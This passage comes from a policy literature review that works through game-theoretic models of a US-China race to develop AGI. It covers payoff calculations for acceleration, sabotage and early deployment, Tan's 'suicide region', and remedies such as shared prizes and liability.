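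They are more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe about inspections because they consider only superintelligence projects, which would need the very largest data centers. Those data centers are easy to see and could be kept apart from military computing. They acknowledge that this would change if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites.

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. The winner gets A and the other country gets B. If either accelerates its program by neglecting safety, both suffer a cost c. A cautious country racing against an accelerating one wins with probability x, which is less than one half. The expected gain from being the only one to accelerate, before subtracting the risk, is

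G = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, then G is 18. With c at 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With c at 25, each prefers to hold back if the other holds back, but to accelerate if the other accelerates. The size of the shared risk therefore determines which game the countries are playing, even if their motives stay the same.

Motives can enter the model through A. Suppose a greedy country values winning at 160, so its G is 36 and it accelerates even when c is 25. A security seeker with the original payoffs then has to ask how likely it is to face such a rival. If it expects a peaceful rival to hold back, it should do so too as long as

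p ≤ 1 − G/c

which here is 0.28. At the 30 percent estimate used in earlier examples, it would race. The hopeful version of the model therefore survives only a modest chance of greed. Abraham and colleagues list identical payoffs, complete information and shared perceptions among their model's limitations, and this is where relaxing them matters most.

In a repeated version of the model, countries choose again each round until one of them reaches AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain if it pays better in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. With c at 10, and each country committed to one strategy throughout, restraint has to pay about 0.9 more per round than racing alone if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. If the chance is 50 percent, restraint has to pay 8 more. A bargain that holds while AGI seems distant may therefore fail as AGI gets closer.

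Root begins with a one-time Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, meaning that each state does better by choosing sabotage, whether or not the other does. Adding sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse or loss of control.

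A state with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs gains nothing by learning its rival's type, since sabotage is its best choice either way. Such a state isn't necessarily greedy. Glaser observed that fear of a greedy rival can give a security seeker the same preferences. But if a state would rather leave a cooperative rival alone, sabotage is not dominant for it, and its choice depends on how much it trusts the rival. Root's result therefore holds despite uncertainty about the rival as long as both states really have Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, which is what people who disagree about motives dispute.

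Tan reaches the gloomiest conclusion. One might expect a large enough shared catastrophe to make every state cautious, but Tan argues that its size drops out of the decision. Suppose that the rival will deploy AGI if the state does not, that any deployment has a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, and that a successful first deployment is worth 10. If the catastrophe costs 100, the state can expect

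0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23

by deploying first, and −30 by waiting. If the catastrophe costs 1,000, the figures are −293 and −300. Deploying first is better by 7 both times, although both results are terrible. Tan calls the conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Smaller accidents would not stop the race either, because the winner would still take everything.

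Neither state in this model has to be greedy to accelerate, since fear of coming second is enough. But the result depends on each state being sure that its rival will accelerate. If there is a chance w that the rival would also wait, then waiting is worth −30(1 − w) when the catastrophe is a loss of 100, and the state should wait if w is at least 0.23. When the loss is 1,000, w needs to be only about 0.02. A greater danger therefore makes a state more cautious if it thinks its rival might wait. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as settled because the race is under way. A government that could convince its rival that it might wait would be playing a game closer to Katzke and Futerman's.

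Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to share the prize, so that coming second is no longer ruinous. This would reassure a security seeker, but a winner that had turned greedy could refuse to share, which would bring back Fearon's commitment problem. The second is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the losses of both players. Liability would deter a developer before it deployed, whatever it planned to do with a victory, but no court could easily impose it on the American or Chinese government.
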